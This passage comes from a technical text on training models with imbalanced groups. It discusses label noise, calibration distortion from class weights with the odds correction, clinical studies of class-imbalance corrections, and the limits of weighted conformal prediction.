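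Training error can't replace held-out error in this plot. If the scarce group's training error falls while its held-out error stays level or rises, the model is probably fitting the peculiarities of the 100 examples. If reweighting changes neither the errors nor the predictions, the network may be fitting every training example exactly, so the developer should try early stopping or a stronger penalty before judging whether reweighting helps.

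Each resample contains only about 63 of the original 100 scarce examples, and the rest are copies, so resampling may overstate the variation in a network that gains nothing from copies. It also can't reveal kinds of scarce cases missing from the original 100.

### Wrong labels in the scarce group

With full weights, one wrong label in the scarce group of the running example counts as much as 99 wrong labels in the common group. Checking the 100 scarce labels by hand is therefore as useful as checking all 9,900 common ones and takes about 1% of the effort.

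Errors in the common group can be even worse when the label defines the groups. If annotators mistakenly give the scarce label to 1% of the 9,900 common cases, 99 common cases enter the scarce group and receive its large weight. About half of the examples with the scarce label are then mislabeled.

Wrong labels also produce high losses, which is a further problem for methods that raise the weight of high-loss groups or examples. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the effect by flipping a share of the training labels at random. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds photographs, in percent.

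| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, group DRO was little more accurate than chance on its worst group. KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones, lost less accuracy there, and POTER, the method Jo and colleagues propose, lost the least.

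POTER sets weights without using the loss. It takes a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and builds a reference set mainly from the scarce groups. It then uses features from a pretrained network to compare each training example with the reference examples that have the same label. Training examples that match poorly get small weights. A landbird wrongly labelled as a waterbird still has the features of a landbird, so it matches the reference waterbirds poorly and gets a small weight.

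Jo and colleagues also put the wrong labels only in the scarce groups. When the share of wrong labels there rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, probably because most of a scarce example's neighbours then had wrong labels too. POTER still reached 78.3%.

These tests do not show how much of the damage came from reweighting, because the comparison under label noise leaves out ordinary training and fixed group weights, which would also suffer from wrong labels. But the comparison does show that weighting examples individually can avoid much of the damage. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) supports this with another method that learns a weight for each example. Nearly all the mislabelled scarce examples received weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with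 up to 40% of the labels corrupted. Both methods need a clean set with known groups and enough scarce cases.

Wrong labels also distort the test. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a two-class model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77% on average, and the measured difference between any two such models is on average a tenth smaller than the true difference.

### How weights change predicted probabilities

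Many users need a probability rather than a yes or no; a doctor, for example, may want to know whether a patient's risk is 2% or 20%. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases given a probability of 10% turn out positive. Weighting by label disrupts calibration unless the target population has the label mix that the weights imply.

Suppose the scarce label has a true probability p at some input, and the model predicts q. With weight w₁ on the scarce label and w₀ on the common one, the expected logistic loss is

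−w₁ · p · log q − w₀ · (1 − p) · log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (w₁/w₀) · p/(1 − p).

Weighting therefore multiplies the odds by the weight ratio, and dividing the model's odds by the same ratio recovers the original probability. In the running example, where the label defines the groups, the ratio is 99. Dividing by it turns a prediction of 50% into 1%, 90% into 8.3%, and 99% into 50%.

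This correction is right if the data the model is used on will have the original mix of 1% and 99%. If the two labels will be equally frequent in that data, the weighted probabilities are already correct. When an attribute defines the groups and the model receives that attribute as an input, both labels in a group have the same weight, so the ratio is 1 and no correction is necessary.

### The evidence from clinical risk models

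In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested the effect of balancing the classes in training data when the outcome is still rare where the model is used. They fitted logistic regressions to simulated data after discarding common cases, copying scarce ones or adding synthetic scarce ones with SMOTE. For logistic regression, copying has the same effect as weighting, apart from chance differences in how often each case is copied.

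They measured the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the model's log-odds to correct the average risk. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. The odds formula predicts an intercept of minus the logarithm of the ratio of common to scarce cases.

| Share with the outcome | Intercept from the odds formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
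| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing also never raised the median area under the ROC curve, so it did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk.

In a case study, models were used to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, and about 20% of the tumours were. With a 50% cut-off, a model trained on the original data detected 31% of the malignant tumours. Balancing the data raised this to around 70%, but so did keeping the original model and lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. The balanced models overestimated risk so much that using them to refer patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more would have been worse than referring nobody, once the harm of unnecessary referrals is counted.

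Later studies mostly agree. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, used simulations to test six kinds of model and found that balancing generally led to overestimated risks. Random forests trained with copied cases were a partial exception, but they too overestimated risk on real intensive-care data. When only 2% of patients had the outcome, balancing improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked patients by risk, but worsened the ranking for several other models. Correcting the intercept afterwards fixed the average predicted risk but did not fix predictions that were too extreme or too moderate.

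In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for the probabilities predicted by models trained on balanced data. In simulations and data from a stroke trial, the correction generally improved calibration and kept the ranking as good as before.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. Balancing did not generally improve ranking and usually made the probabilities less accurate. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had. The formula predicts that balancing will lower the intercept by 3.2. For the XGBoost model, copying cases lowered it by 3.1 and discarding cases by 3.2, but SMOTE lowered it by only 1.6.

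The formula does not hold for SMOTE because the synthetic cases change both what the scarce class looks like and how common it is. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, likewise found that the odds correction did not repair models trained with SMOTE, but refitting the probabilities on held-out data did. Liu measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across five data sets and two kinds of tree-based model.

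| Training | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Copied scarce cases | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Discarded common cases | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then refitted probabilities | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Here weights, copies and SMOTE improved the ranking slightly, unlike in most of the clinical tests. Because class weights had little effect, Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data rather than from rebalancing the loss. More likely, these flexible tree models fit their training data so closely that neither weights nor copies can change the probabilities much. In logistic regression, where the model can't fit every case, weights would cause the full distortion.

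On the most imbalanced data set, where 1.4% of cases were positive, discarding common cases raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small number of cases left, because a model trained on a balanced sample of about 50 did equally badly. But that sample had the same artificial class mix, so the test can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of class mix.

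Refitting also needs scarce cases. With 13 positive cases, an estimated intercept has a standard error of at least 0.28, so the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.7. The formula needs no extra data, so it is the better first step after plain weighting or copying. Either way, the developer has to measure calibration to know whether the correction worked, but Liu notes that studies of imbalanced data rarely measure it.

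### How weights reduce the evidence for testing

Weights can also be necessary after training, when the held-out data have a different mix from the target. Weighted conformal prediction, introduced earlier, uses weighted held-out examples to set the width of a prediction interval. To be safe, the method treats the new case itself as a possible extreme error. If the new case has weight w, the share of the total weight that goes to this unknown error is

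w / (sum of the held-out weights + w).

When this share exceeds 5%, the method can't give a finite 95% interval. Without weights, 19 held-out examples are enough for a finite interval. A scarce case in the running example has a weight of 50, so it needs 950 held-out examples with the original mix, and only nine or ten of those would be scarce.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, studied the same limit in anomaly detection. Their system scores how unusual each new case is and compares that score with the scores of normal held-out cases. The p-value is the weighted share of scores at least as high, counting the new case itself. The formula above therefore gives the smallest possible p-value, however unusual the case. With 1,000 held-out examples, a case with a weight of 50 cannot have a p-value below 4.8%, compared with 0.1% without weights.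 A system that tests many cases at once needs much smaller p-values to limit false alarms.

On a set of breast-tumour measurements with 178 training cases, the unweighted method detected 28% of the anomalies on average, and the weighted method detected none. A common remedy replaces the smallest p-value with a random number between zero and that value. This raised the weighted method's detection rate to 9%, but whether it flags a given anomaly then depends partly on the random number. With the same remedy, the unweighted method detected 44%, though with more false alarms than the test was meant to allow.

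Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted scores, so that p-values can fall below the limit. This detected 35% of the anomalies with weights and 39% without. But the method no longer guarantees its false-alarm rate in small samples, because it assumes the curve is accurate beyond the highest observed scores. On a data set with 2,199 training cases, weighting lowered the standard method's detection rate only slightly, from 26% to 25%.
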